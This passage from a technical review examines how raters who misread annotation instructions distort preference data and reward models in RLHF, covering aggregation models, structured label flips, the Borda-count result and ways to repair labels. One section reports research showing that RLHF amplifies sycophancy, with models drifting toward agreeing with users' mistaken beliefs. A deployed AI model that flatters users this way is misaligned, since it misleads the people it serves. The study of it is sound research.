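Comparing groups of raters doesn't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the instructions leads every rater in a pool to usually misjudge the same 20% of items. If each rater is wrong on 90% of those items and 10% of the rest, each is wrong on 26% overall.

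| | If their errors were independent | With the shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters are both wrong | 6.8% | 17% |
| Two raters agree | 61.5% | 82% |

The Dawid-Skene model wrongly treats such agreement as evidence of accuracy. For an agreement rate of 0.82, the earlier formula gives 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, but the true accuracy is 74%. Hiring more raters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on the affected items.

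Gold questions can reveal a misreading that raters share. If two raters each miss 26 of 100 gold questions and their errors are independent, they should both miss about seven of the same questions. If they both miss 17, their errors probably have a common cause. Hard questions can also produce overlapping errors, but raters usually split on a hard question, whereas raters who share a misreading mostly give the same wrong answer.

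*Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) describes a large real-world case of shared error. In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers sorted images into smooth galaxies, disks and artifacts. The majority of 20 volunteers was wrong on 23% of images. The volunteers may not have misread the instructions, since some images mislead people much as optical illusions do, but the effect on the labels is similar.

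Their solution is to let the confusion matrix depend on the item. If x_i lists the features of item i, the row of the matrix for right answer t is

C_i(t, ·) = softmax(x_iΩ_t + ε_t),

where Ω_t and ε_t are numbers the model learns, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The model can therefore learn that volunteers often mistake smooth galaxies of certain sizes for disks. In preference data, it could learn that raters usually choose a refusal when a harmless request contains violent words.

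The full model mixes this shared matrix with a fixed matrix for each rater. Most raters provide far too little data to fit a separate feature-dependent matrix for each one. The model is therefore better suited to a mistake that most of the pool makes than to one rater's partial misreading.

In one test, majority voting was correct on 76% of images and the full model on 94%. The model corrected three quarters of the majority's mistakes and introduced only one new mistake. But it was given the correct answers for 500 other images, and models with item features did better than the rest only when they were given some correct answers. The reference answers also came from a correction that experts had designed around three of the 52 features, which favors a model that uses those features.

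Extra raters didn't replace this expert knowledge. Raising the number of volunteers per image above three made the Dawid-Skene model less accurate. The money would be better spent on having an expert label some items, ideally those the model is least certain about. Kamar and colleagues found that choosing those items improved accuracy faster than choosing items at random.

### Grouping raters by their errors

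Often only some raters share a mistake. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, find such groups by placing each image at a point in a space with a few dimensions. Each rater has a direction w in that space and a threshold τ, and

P(rater says yes) = Φ(w·x − τ),

where x is the image's position and Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. Several kinds of misreading fit naturally into this model. An inverted rater's direction points the opposite way, a wrong-criterion rater's direction points elsewhere, and an overly strict rater has the wrong threshold.

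The researchers tested this on drawings of imaginary creatures called greebles. They told some workers to sort the creatures by height and others by color. Using only the labels, the model found two groups that matched the two sets of instructions. It also found a few workers whose labels were inverted. The researchers traced this error to their own color instructions, which were ambiguous and which some people had understood backwards. Researchers rarely both detect inverted raters and trace the error to their own wording.

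In another experiment, 40 workers judged whether each of 240 pictures showed a duck. Some workers accepted only ducks, some also accepted grebes (a similar-looking water bird), and others accepted ducks, grebes and geese. The model was right on 75.4% of pictures, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. The groups probably differed in their knowledge of birds, since the question was clear. Few preference datasets have anywhere near 40 judgments per item.

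Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, describe a model that groups raters with similar confusion matrices. Each rater's matrix is a variation on the group's, so the model can give a reasonable estimate of the matrix for a rater who has judged only a few items. It also determines the number of groups. Across four datasets with almost 1.4 million labels, it was on average 8% more accurate than established methods with the same amount of data. Moreno, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015) also infer the groups and the right answers together.

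Raters with similar confusion matrices can make mistakes on different items. Venanzi and colleagues' model could therefore group people who always choose the longer reply with people who choose at random. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given their matrices and the right answer. Grouping raters by their regression coefficients for features such as length and refusals may be a better way to find people who share a misreading.

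A third approach, GroupAnno, starts with groups that the developer already knows. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, describe a rater's chance of labeling correctly as

average + effects of the rater's groups + individual effect.

The GroupAnno study grouped raters by demographic traits. Native English speakers labeled 16.9% of the Wikipedia comments they rated as toxic, and non-native speakers labeled 11.8%. Classifiers trained with GroupAnno did slightly better than those trained with other methods. On personal attacks, they scored 0.968 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.960 for the next best method. The test used only comments on which more than 80% of raters agreed and treated the majority's answer as correct, so it couldn't show whether GroupAnno corrects mistakes that most raters share.

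Developers could apply the same formula to raters grouped by trainer, by version of the instructions or by the language they read them in.

### Misreading or different values

Suppose 30% of raters prefer a refusal whenever a request sounds dangerous. They may have misunderstood the rule, or they may have understood it and think it is too permissive. The votes would look the same either way, just as an inverted rater's votes look the same as an adversarial rater's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that earlier work proved that identifying different types of raters requires rankings of at least three replies. Such rankings could help find the group but wouldn't show whether its members misunderstood the rule or disagreed with it.

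The two explanations call for different responses. Saravanan and colleagues propose that developers personalize the model for different users when most raters have a preference but persistently disagree. Consistent misreaders also produce persistent disagreement, so a developer who followed this rule could build a misunderstanding into the product. The researchers themselves say that persistent disagreement isn't always meaningful pluralism. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, that estimates of rater ability may be biased against people with valid minority views.

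Knowing how raters were grouped can help explain why groups disagree. If the developer assigned raters to trainers at random and each trainer's group rates differently, different values are an unlikely explanation. Disagreement between demographic groups is harder to interpret. Non-native speakers may have labeled fewer comments as toxic because they have different standards, missed some insults or misread the English instructions.

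#### What the instructions settle

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) separates unclear instructions from rater error. Instructions are ambiguous if they allow several interpretations and vague if they don't define where to draw a line. The valid response set contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, and an item is indeterminate if that set has more than one answer.

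In one example, raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no. A Dutch person may know it as a wartime slur and answer yes. Both answers are valid, so neither rater has made an error.

The framework is for evaluating language models, but its logic also applies to raters. Suppose two raters each disagree with the reference answers on 30 of 100 items, and 20 of the 100 are indeterminate, with either answer valid:

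| Rater | Disagreements on the 80 clear items | Disagreements on the 20 indeterminate items | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a dissenter | 12 | 18 | 88 |
| Probably a misreader | 28 | 2 | 72 |

A developer who knew only that 20 items were indeterminate could say that each rater gave between 70 and 90 valid answers. A developer who also knew which items were indeterminate could tell the two raters apart.

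Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items with low agreement as indeterminate. This is risky when raters share a misreading. If half of them misread a clear rule, the votes will split and the item will look indeterminate, so the misreaders' errors will pass as legitimate disagreement. If nearly all of them misread it, the item will look clear, but the majority answer will be wrong. Someone needs to read the instructions and decide which answers they allow.

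#### Asking the raters

The most direct test is to ask two questions about a disputed pair: which reply do the instructions favor, and which do you prefer? For a request that only sounds dangerous, the answers might be:

| Rater | Reply the instructions favor | Reply the rater prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The helpful reply | The helpful reply |
| Misreader | The refusal | Either |
| Dissenter | The helpful reply | The refusal |

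Written reasons can provide similar evidence if several raters cite the same sentence of the instructions and misstate it in the same way.

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine people who had labeled data on Mechanical Turk. One said earlier tasks had led them to expect true hate speech to involve something like a call to violence. A person who carried that definition into a task with a broader one would consistently misread the instructions. Another worker considered their own experience part of what the client was paying for, so they might knowingly depart from the instructions rather than misread them.

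Interview answers can also conflict. One worker said that some things were "worth planting your feet in the ground for", even if it got them in trouble, but said of rules about hate speech that "you follow the rules", even when they disagreed. The researchers found that workers usually put the instructions ahead of their own values because they wanted to be paid, which gives workers who disagree a reason to hide it.

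#### Rating again after a clarification

Clearer instructions can help test whether a whole group is misreading the task, just as they can expose a single inverted rater. If raters still disagree after receiving them, the disagreement probably has a cause other than misreading. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' main study, 109 workers labeled tweets as hate speech or not, first with little guidance and later with definitions and examples of five categories. Agreement barely changed, rising from 0.149 to 0.161 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Left-leaning workers matched the experts' labels 70.3% of the time at first and 68.7% later, while the rate for right-leaning workers fell from 62.6% to 53.6%.

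The gap persisted, which suggests that missing definitions weren't its main cause. But workers labeled different tweets in the two phases, and in the later phase they also had to choose a category. The experts were also making judgments about a contested subject, so lower agreement with them isn't necessarily a sign of error.

A cleaner test would change only the disputed sentence. The developer could ask everyone in the group to judge the same pairs again, giving the new wording to a randomly chosen half. If answers change mainly in that half, the wording caused the change. Even then, some of those raters may have held different values all along and complied only once the rule became explicit. The developer could also ask them what they thought the old sentence meant.

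#### Language models as checkers

A language model can check labels against the instructions much more cheaply than an interviewer can. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. Their method puts an item and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asks the model to label the same item. The model could copy that label, so if it gives a different one, the method flags the original as probably unreasonable.

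One study used language models to flag unreasonable labels for subjective qualities, such as the emotions in a tweet. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's judgments matched people's far better than chance, but the match for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B was not clearly better than chance. The models accepted different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when those annotators often disagreed. Replacing the flagged labels hardly improved classifiers trained on the data, with scores rising from 0.652 to 0.653 on one dataset and from 0.689 to 0.692 on another.

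This kind of check may miss a wrong-criterion rater, because a refusal can look reasonable in any single pair even when always choosing refusals breaks the rules. The result can also depend on the examples in the prompt. In a test with slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed, the models could accept either the community's labels or outsiders' labels, depending on which appeared in the examples. If the examples came from raters who misread the instructions, a model might accept the misreading too. A developer could reduce both risks by giving the model the full instructions, several of the rater's choices at once and examples that an expert has checked.

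Chochlakis and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method to keep minority views out of a dataset. They recommend showing a flagged item to the original annotator again instead of always accepting the model's correction.

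## What misread labels do to a reward model

If a developer doesn't catch a rater who misreads the instructions, that rater's labels go into training with everyone else's. The harm depends heavily on where the wrong labels fall. Wrong labels spread evenly over the data mostly narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for better and worse replies, but the same number concentrated in one subject can make the model score the worse reply higher on that subject.

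### How wrong labels shrink a score gap

Suppose reply A truly scores 2 points higher than reply B, so careful raters choose A 88% of the time. If a share P of all labels favors A, the expected Bradley-Terry loss, as Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, write it, is

−[P log σ(d) + (1 − P) log σ(−d)],

where d is the gap in the model's scores. Labels for A push d up and labels for B push it down. The two pushes balance when σ(d) = P, so the learned gap is

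d = log(P / (1 − P)).

With correct labels, P is 0.881 and d is 2. If 20% of the labels come from guessers, P falls to 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805, and the learned gap is 1.42. If 20% come from inverted raters instead, P falls to 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728, and the learned gap is 0.99.

| True gap | Learned gap with 20% guessers | Learned gap with 20% inverted raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
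| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |

Reversed labels shrink large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels reversed, no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the reward model doesn't clearly separate a minor flaw from a disastrous one. Reinforcement learning then discourages the disastrous reply less, because the difference in reward shrinks while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same.

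The better reply still scores higher in every row. Guessers alone cannot reverse the order, however many there are, and inverted raters reverse it only when they supply more than half the labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that errors favoring one position, such as those of a rater who always clicks left, affect the loss the same way as errors that fall equally on both positions.

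These calculations treat each pair as if many people had judged it. Most pairs have only one label, so a reward network has to learn from groups of similar pairs, and the effect of reversed labels depends on their share within each group.

### When reversed labels gather in one subject

Suppose that medical questions make up a tenth of the data and that inverted raters supply 60% of the labels on them. Every other label is correct. Only 6% of all labels are reversed, but for a medical pair with a true gap of 2,

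P = 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.424,

and the learned gap is −0.31. The model now prefers the worse medical reply.

This can easily happen when developers assign work by expertise. Suppose 50 raters each do the same amount of work. Five of them have medical training and get all the medical questions, and three of those five read the scale backwards. If the developer had assigned the questions at random, the same three people would have reversed about 6% of the labels in every subject. The learned gap would then have been 1.62 in every subject, and the order would have stayed correct.

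A subject is more likely to come out reversed when fewer raters cover it. If 6% of raters in a large pool invert their labels and each subject has one rater, about 6% of subjects will come out reversed. With three raters per subject, at least two must invert their labels to reverse the result, which happens in about 1% of subjects. With five, about 0.2% of subjects come out reversed.

Having raters specialize by language or giving each outside company its own type of prompt has the same effect. Changing the instructions partway through a project can also create a reversed group if the prompts change at the same time and many raters keep following the old rule.

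Random assignment doesn't help when the misreading applies to only one kind of item. If 60% of raters think they should prefer a refusal whenever a request sounds violent, they will still supply about 60% of the labels on harmless requests that sound violent.

Training on other subjects may protect a reward network from some of these reversals. If it has learned that false statements are bad in history and law, it may apply that to medicine too. But it can also learn a separate standard for medical questions.

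### Blending two standards

Wrong-criterion raters add a second standard to the reward. If a share m of raters judge by length and the rest by accuracy, then

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − m)σ(accuracy gap) + mσ(length gap).

For small gaps, the reward model learns a gap of roughly (1 − m) times the accuracy gap plus m times the length gap, a mixture that may not match anyone's opinion.

Raters who misread the instructions can reverse a reward model's preference when two replies are close in accuracy. Suppose 30% of raters judge by length and the other 70% correctly judge by accuracy. Reply A is more accurate than reply B by 0.5 points, and the raters who judge by length see a gap of 2 in favor of the longer reply. If A is also longer, the model learns a gap of 0.85 in A's favor. If B is longer, the model learns a gap of 0.11 in B's favor, so it prefers the less accurate reply. When A is more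 accurate by 2 points, the model still prefers A by 0.63 even if B is longer.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a labeler of this kind by adding a random second direction, with adjustable strength, to the 20 weights that define the true standard. In such a setup, if the second direction is as strong as the true standard and unrelated to it, the labeler disagrees with the true standard on about a quarter of pairs. A rater who is right 75% of the time could therefore be giving an irrelevant quality as much weight as the one the developer asked for.

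Optimization makes a blended reward more harmful. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the analysis starts from the known formula for the best language model under a given reward and drift penalty. If the starting model writes reply y with probability π₀(y), the trained model writes it with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(t × reward of y),

where t, the optimization pressure, is 1 divided by the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B in the example above, where B is longer and has a learned lead of 0.11. At t = 1, the trained model writes B 53% of the time. At t = 10, it writes B 76% of the time. With correct labels, the same pressure would have cut B to less than 1%.

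Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any trait g, such as being long or agreeing with the user,

change in the trait's average = Cov(g, e^(t × reward)) / (average of e^(t × reward)),

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's replies. Under weak pressure, the change is about t × Cov(g, reward), so a trait spreads if replies that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring replies matter most, and a few long replies with exceptional scores can make length spread even if long replies score lower on average. A trait that the starting model almost never shows changes little at first.

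The researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, and traced it to labelers who favor agreement. A rater who thinks a helpful reply supports the user would have that bias. In the researchers' experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and the models drifted as predicted in every configuration. The summarizer that learned to copy sentences may reflect the same process.

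Choosing the reply with the highest reward out of N has a similar effect, but the choice depends only on the order of the scores. With unlimited data, it would stay the same if fewer than half the labels were reversed, evenly across comparisons, but a preference for length in the labels would still affect it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more general account of what a model learns when raters apply different standards. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the rater is and what the rater thinks the task is. They note that raters who interpret the instructions differently may in effect be labeling for different objectives.

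Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals a reply's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

The Borda count can favor a reply that most raters consider second best. Suppose the instructions ask for accuracy, and there are three replies to a question. A is short and fully accurate, B is the longest and has a small error, and C is medium-length and mostly wrong. If 60% of raters judge by accuracy and 40% by length, they vote as follows:

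| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average and gets the highest score. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored highest. So a minority of misreaders can change which reply the model scores highest, and whether they do can depend on which other replies the raters compared.

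Inverted raters are less dangerous in this respect. If a share ε of labels is reversed evenly, a reply with an average win rate of w ends up with

ε + (1 − 2ε)w.

This rises with w whenever ε is below one half, so the ranking stays the same.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who slightly prefer not to hear about grants for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of each reply from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If a few raters correctly spot a dangerous error but a careless majority slightly prefers the dangerous reply's style, the reward model may learn the majority's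 choice.

They tested the effect of mixed standards on Anthropic's data, in which some raters picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained models on each set and on both together, then checked how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
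|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Here the difference in standards was deliberate, and the combined model still preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. A misunderstanding that split the raters the same way would produce similar data, but the developer wouldn't know there were two standards to separate.

The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of just one. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful data and 77% for the harmless data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer can treat a drop like this as a sign that raters are applying different standards, whatever the reason.

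A rater's standard can also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Averaging across raters wouldn't remove such shifts, even if each rater worked independently. They offer this as a hypothesis and haven't measured it.

### Raters who don't notice a reversed choice

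Raters may not notice when the system records the opposite of their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the better of two AI replies in 20 pairs. Immediately after four of the choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and the objection rate was close to that in an earlier experiment with photographs of faces.

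The written explanations suggest that many people remembered their real choice:

| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure therefore overstates how many people adopted a choice they hadn't made. A developer who compared the explanations with the recorded labels could have found evidence of a reversal in 87 cases (43.5%), but in another 42 the explanation would have supported the wrong label. Showing both replies might help people notice a reversal, since the page showed only one and didn't say whether it had been A or B. Wu used language models to classify the explanations and checked those classifications by hand.

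The participants chose normally and the software swapped their choices, so the experiment didn't test misreading. But it suggests that asking raters to confirm their choices is a poor safeguard against reversed labels.

### Reward models trained on random flips

Wu also measured how reversed labels affect reward models. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which had 160,800 pairs, after reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels at random. All tests used the original labels on 8,552 other pairs.

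For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. Based on a fitted curve, the gap halved at 16% reversed labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25% or sooner, so Gemma's gap shrank more slowly than predicted. Training on the data only once may be part of the reason, since the formula assumes that the model fits the labels fully.

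The models' choices changed more than their accuracy did. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Many of these changes corrected wrong answers, which largely offset the new errors in the accuracy figure. Models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. Even when trained on 50% reversed labels, which contain no information about quality, DeBERTa tended to score longer replies higher.

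To see how this would affect a language model's output, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Its picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random reply. This improvement shrank as more training labels were reversed and disappeared when half were reversed. Yet every reward model gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more replies, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

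Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a seven-level scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random levels, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models:

| Labels replaced | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
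| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

The model did surprisingly well with three quarters of its labels replaced, but the replacements were random, like labels from raters who guess rather than raters who misread the instructions. A random level favors the wrong reply only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of those on pairs with a clear preference.

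The same study tests "systematic shift noise", which is meant to represent raters who put their thresholds in the wrong place. Moving every label by one level left the RewardBench score at 84.6%. But each label moved up or down at random, whereas an overly strict rater errs in the same direction every time. Moving a label one level also can't reverse a preference between two replies, because there is an "about equal" level in between. The test therefore provides little evidence about inverted raters or raters who are consistently too strict.

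### Structured flips

Researchers usually test robustness by reversing labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol. A few studies make the reversals depend on the content of the pair, which is closer to what a misreader does.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reversed labels according to the replies' length, how predictable their text was and how far apart they scored. A randomly initialized formula combined these features into a flip probability, and the researchers reversed every pair on which it exceeded 80%. Some kinds of pair were therefore almost entirely reversed and others untouched. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO and tested it on labels they hadn't reversed. A win rate below 50% means that another AI model, acting as judge,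 preferred the replies from before preference training:

| Labels reversed | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with an unusually clear difference between chosen and rejected replies, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only five points but made the model's writing worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance while the win rate barely changed. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to reply quality on both datasets. A loss designed for flipped labels did much better on HH_Golden. The table doesn't compare these reversals with random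 ones at the same rate, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the structure of the reversals.

Wu made that comparison by reversing either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Reversing the pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model, compared with 23% after reversing the pairs with the widest gaps and 20% after reversing a random 30%.

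The damage from reversing close pairs is puzzling because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing clear pairs should do more harm. When two replies are nearly equal, P is close to one half, and reversing every label leaves it close to one half. Labels on close pairs seem to be less consistent. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from the same dataset 12 times each, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of the closest fifth, compared with more than half of the clearest fifth. Until someone explains or repeats Wu's result, it is safer to conclude that it matters which labels are reversed than that reversing close pairs always does the most harm.

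Making errors depend on difficulty isn't enough to imitate misreading. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used labels that state which of two preferences is stronger, and flipped them more often when the two preferences were similar in strength. It did this by raising the temperature of the Bradley-Terry formula, which moves every probability toward one half but never past it. The paper's method was robust to these errors, but the correct answer was still the more likely one on every item.

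### Poor votes in chatbot rankings

Random and directed errors also have different effects on public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 of its votes on 64 models and replaced 10% with either random votes, as apathetic visitors might cast, or votes for a chosen model, as an adversary might:

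| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% votes for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up five places and another down five. This is consistent with the earlier result that guessers never reverse the order, because that result assumes unlimited data. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, and models in the middle of a ranking often have very similar scores, so a little extra noise can change their order. More votes would reduce this problem.

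Votes for a chosen model moved each of the three up by 4 to 11 places. More votes with the same bias wouldn't correct the error. The test assumes a rather strong adversary, because 10% of all votes is more than any of these models received. Zhao and colleagues argue that an adversary could get that many votes for a new model, since the site shows new models more often.

The study didn't test misreading, but voters who apply the wrong criterion would unintentionally have a similar effect. If 10% of visitors think they should reward the longest reply, their votes will consistently favor the models that write the most.

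### Why robustness to random flips isn't enough

The experiments differ in whether they could make the wrong answer the more common label on some kind of pair:

| Experiment | Errors | Could the wrong answer become more common on some kind of pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, 10–30% of labels reversed | Random | No |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, random levels | Random | No |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, one-level shifts | Random direction | No |
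| Xu, Ye and colleagues | Structured by features of the pair | Yes |
| Wu, only close or only clear pairs reversed | Structured by score gap | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, random votes | Random | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, votes for one model | Structured by model | Yes |

When 30% of labels are reversed at random, about 70% stay unchanged in every large group of pairs, such as medicine or programming. A network that learns the most common answer in each group will usually be right, and more data makes it more reliable. If the same 30% falls entirely on three subjects out of ten, the most common answer in those subjects is wrong, and more data makes the network more confident in the mistake. A method that tolerates 30% random flips may therefore fail with 6% structured flips, as in the medical example.

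### Why held-out accuracy can hide the damage

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held out from training. If the same raters supplied both sets, the test labels contain the same misreadings. Return to the medical example, in which inverted raters supplied 60% of the labels on a tenth of the data, and suppose every pair has a true gap of 2. One reward model prefers the better reply everywhere, and another prefers the worse reply on medical questions:

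| Reward model | Accuracy on correct test labels | Accuracy on misread test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 88.1% | 83.5% |
| Wrong on medical questions | 80.5% | 85.0% |

A developer who has only the misread labels would choose the wrong model. Breaking the results down by subject wouldn't help much, because the wrong model would score 58% on the medical questions, which would make medicine look difficult, and the right model would score 42%, which would make that model look broken.

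Evenly spread reversals can also make a good model look bad. If 20% of test labels are reversed at random, the model that is right everywhere scores 73% instead of 88%. The developer may blame the model when much of the measured error comes from the reversed labels.

The flip experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers left the test labels unchanged. With 10% of labels reversed, Wu could see a loss of 0.9 points only by comparing the model with one trained on the original labels. Statistical tests could reliably detect a loss that large, but they needed several trained models or a clean one for comparison, and a developer with misread labels may have neither. The original labels may also contain misreadings, which this kind of experiment can't detect.

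Wrong labels can go unnoticed for a long time, even in popular datasets. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI model. People found the bug only by reading examples by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples.

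## Repairing the data, the instructions and the training

Dropping a misreader's labels is justified if they do more harm than good. Reversing them is justified only if the rater had the scale backwards throughout. Replacing each label with a probability requires an estimate of the rater's error rate. Collecting new judgments avoids relying on the old ones but costs money. All four methods repair only the existing data, so the next rater may make the same mistake unless the developer also corrects the instructions.

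### One rater with 2,000 labels

Suppose a suspect rater has supplied 2,000 labels. A sound rater would have labeled 80% of the pairs correctly, and a new judgment costs $1. The developer first spends $200 on 50 diagnostic gold questions, like those described earlier, to distinguish an inverted rater from one who guesses or always picks the longer reply.

If the longer reply is the more accurate one in 60% of the 2,000 pairs, the options compare as follows:

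| Diagnosis | Right if kept | Right if reversed | Cheapest way to get 2,000 sound labels | Total cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 400 | 1,600 | Reverse the old ones | $200 |
| Judges by length | 1,200 | 800 | Collect new ones | $2,200 |
| Guesser | 1,000 | 1,000 | Collect new ones | $2,200 |

Reversing the inverted rater's labels saves $2,000. For the other two raters, the developer can also drop the labels without buying replacements. That makes sense if the dropped labels are 2% of a large dataset, but not if they came from one of the few raters who judged medical questions.

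Reversal harms the labels of the rater who judges by length because that rater was often right:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Right before reversal | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply is more accurate | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Shorter reply is more accurate | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Reversing the labels corrects 800 errors and adds 1,200 new ones. If the shorter reply were more accurate in 60% of pairs, reversal would raise the number of correct labels from 800 to 1,200. But every label would then favor the shorter reply, and a reward model would learn to reward brevity instead of length.

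A reasonable rule is to reverse a rater's labels only if the rater is wrong on most pairs of every kind. If the rater is right on some kinds and wrong on others, the developer should drop or relabel the kinds the rater got wrong. If the rater is right about half the time on every kind, the developer should drop all of that rater's labels.

The second part of this rule can save a lot of money. The rater who preferred refusals to anything that sounded violent did well on the 80% of pairs without a refusal. If that rater had labeled 2,000 pairs, the developer could keep 1,600 of the labels and relabel the other 400 pairs for $400.

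The developer should also check the labels by date before choosing a repair. If a rater read the scale backwards for only the first 1,000 pairs, reversing just those labels would bring the number of correct labels to 1,600.

### Replacing labels with probabilities

A developer who is unsure whether a label is right can train on the probability that it is, rather than the label. RGPO, described earlier, keeps a single answer for each pair and, according to Huang and colleagues, scales the size of the update. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each label is right and uses it in training. It also tracks who gave each label.

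RE-PO puts CrowdBT's formula inside DPO. If p is the model's current probability that the chosen reply is better, and η is the chance that this rater reports a judgment the right way round, the chance that the label is right is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

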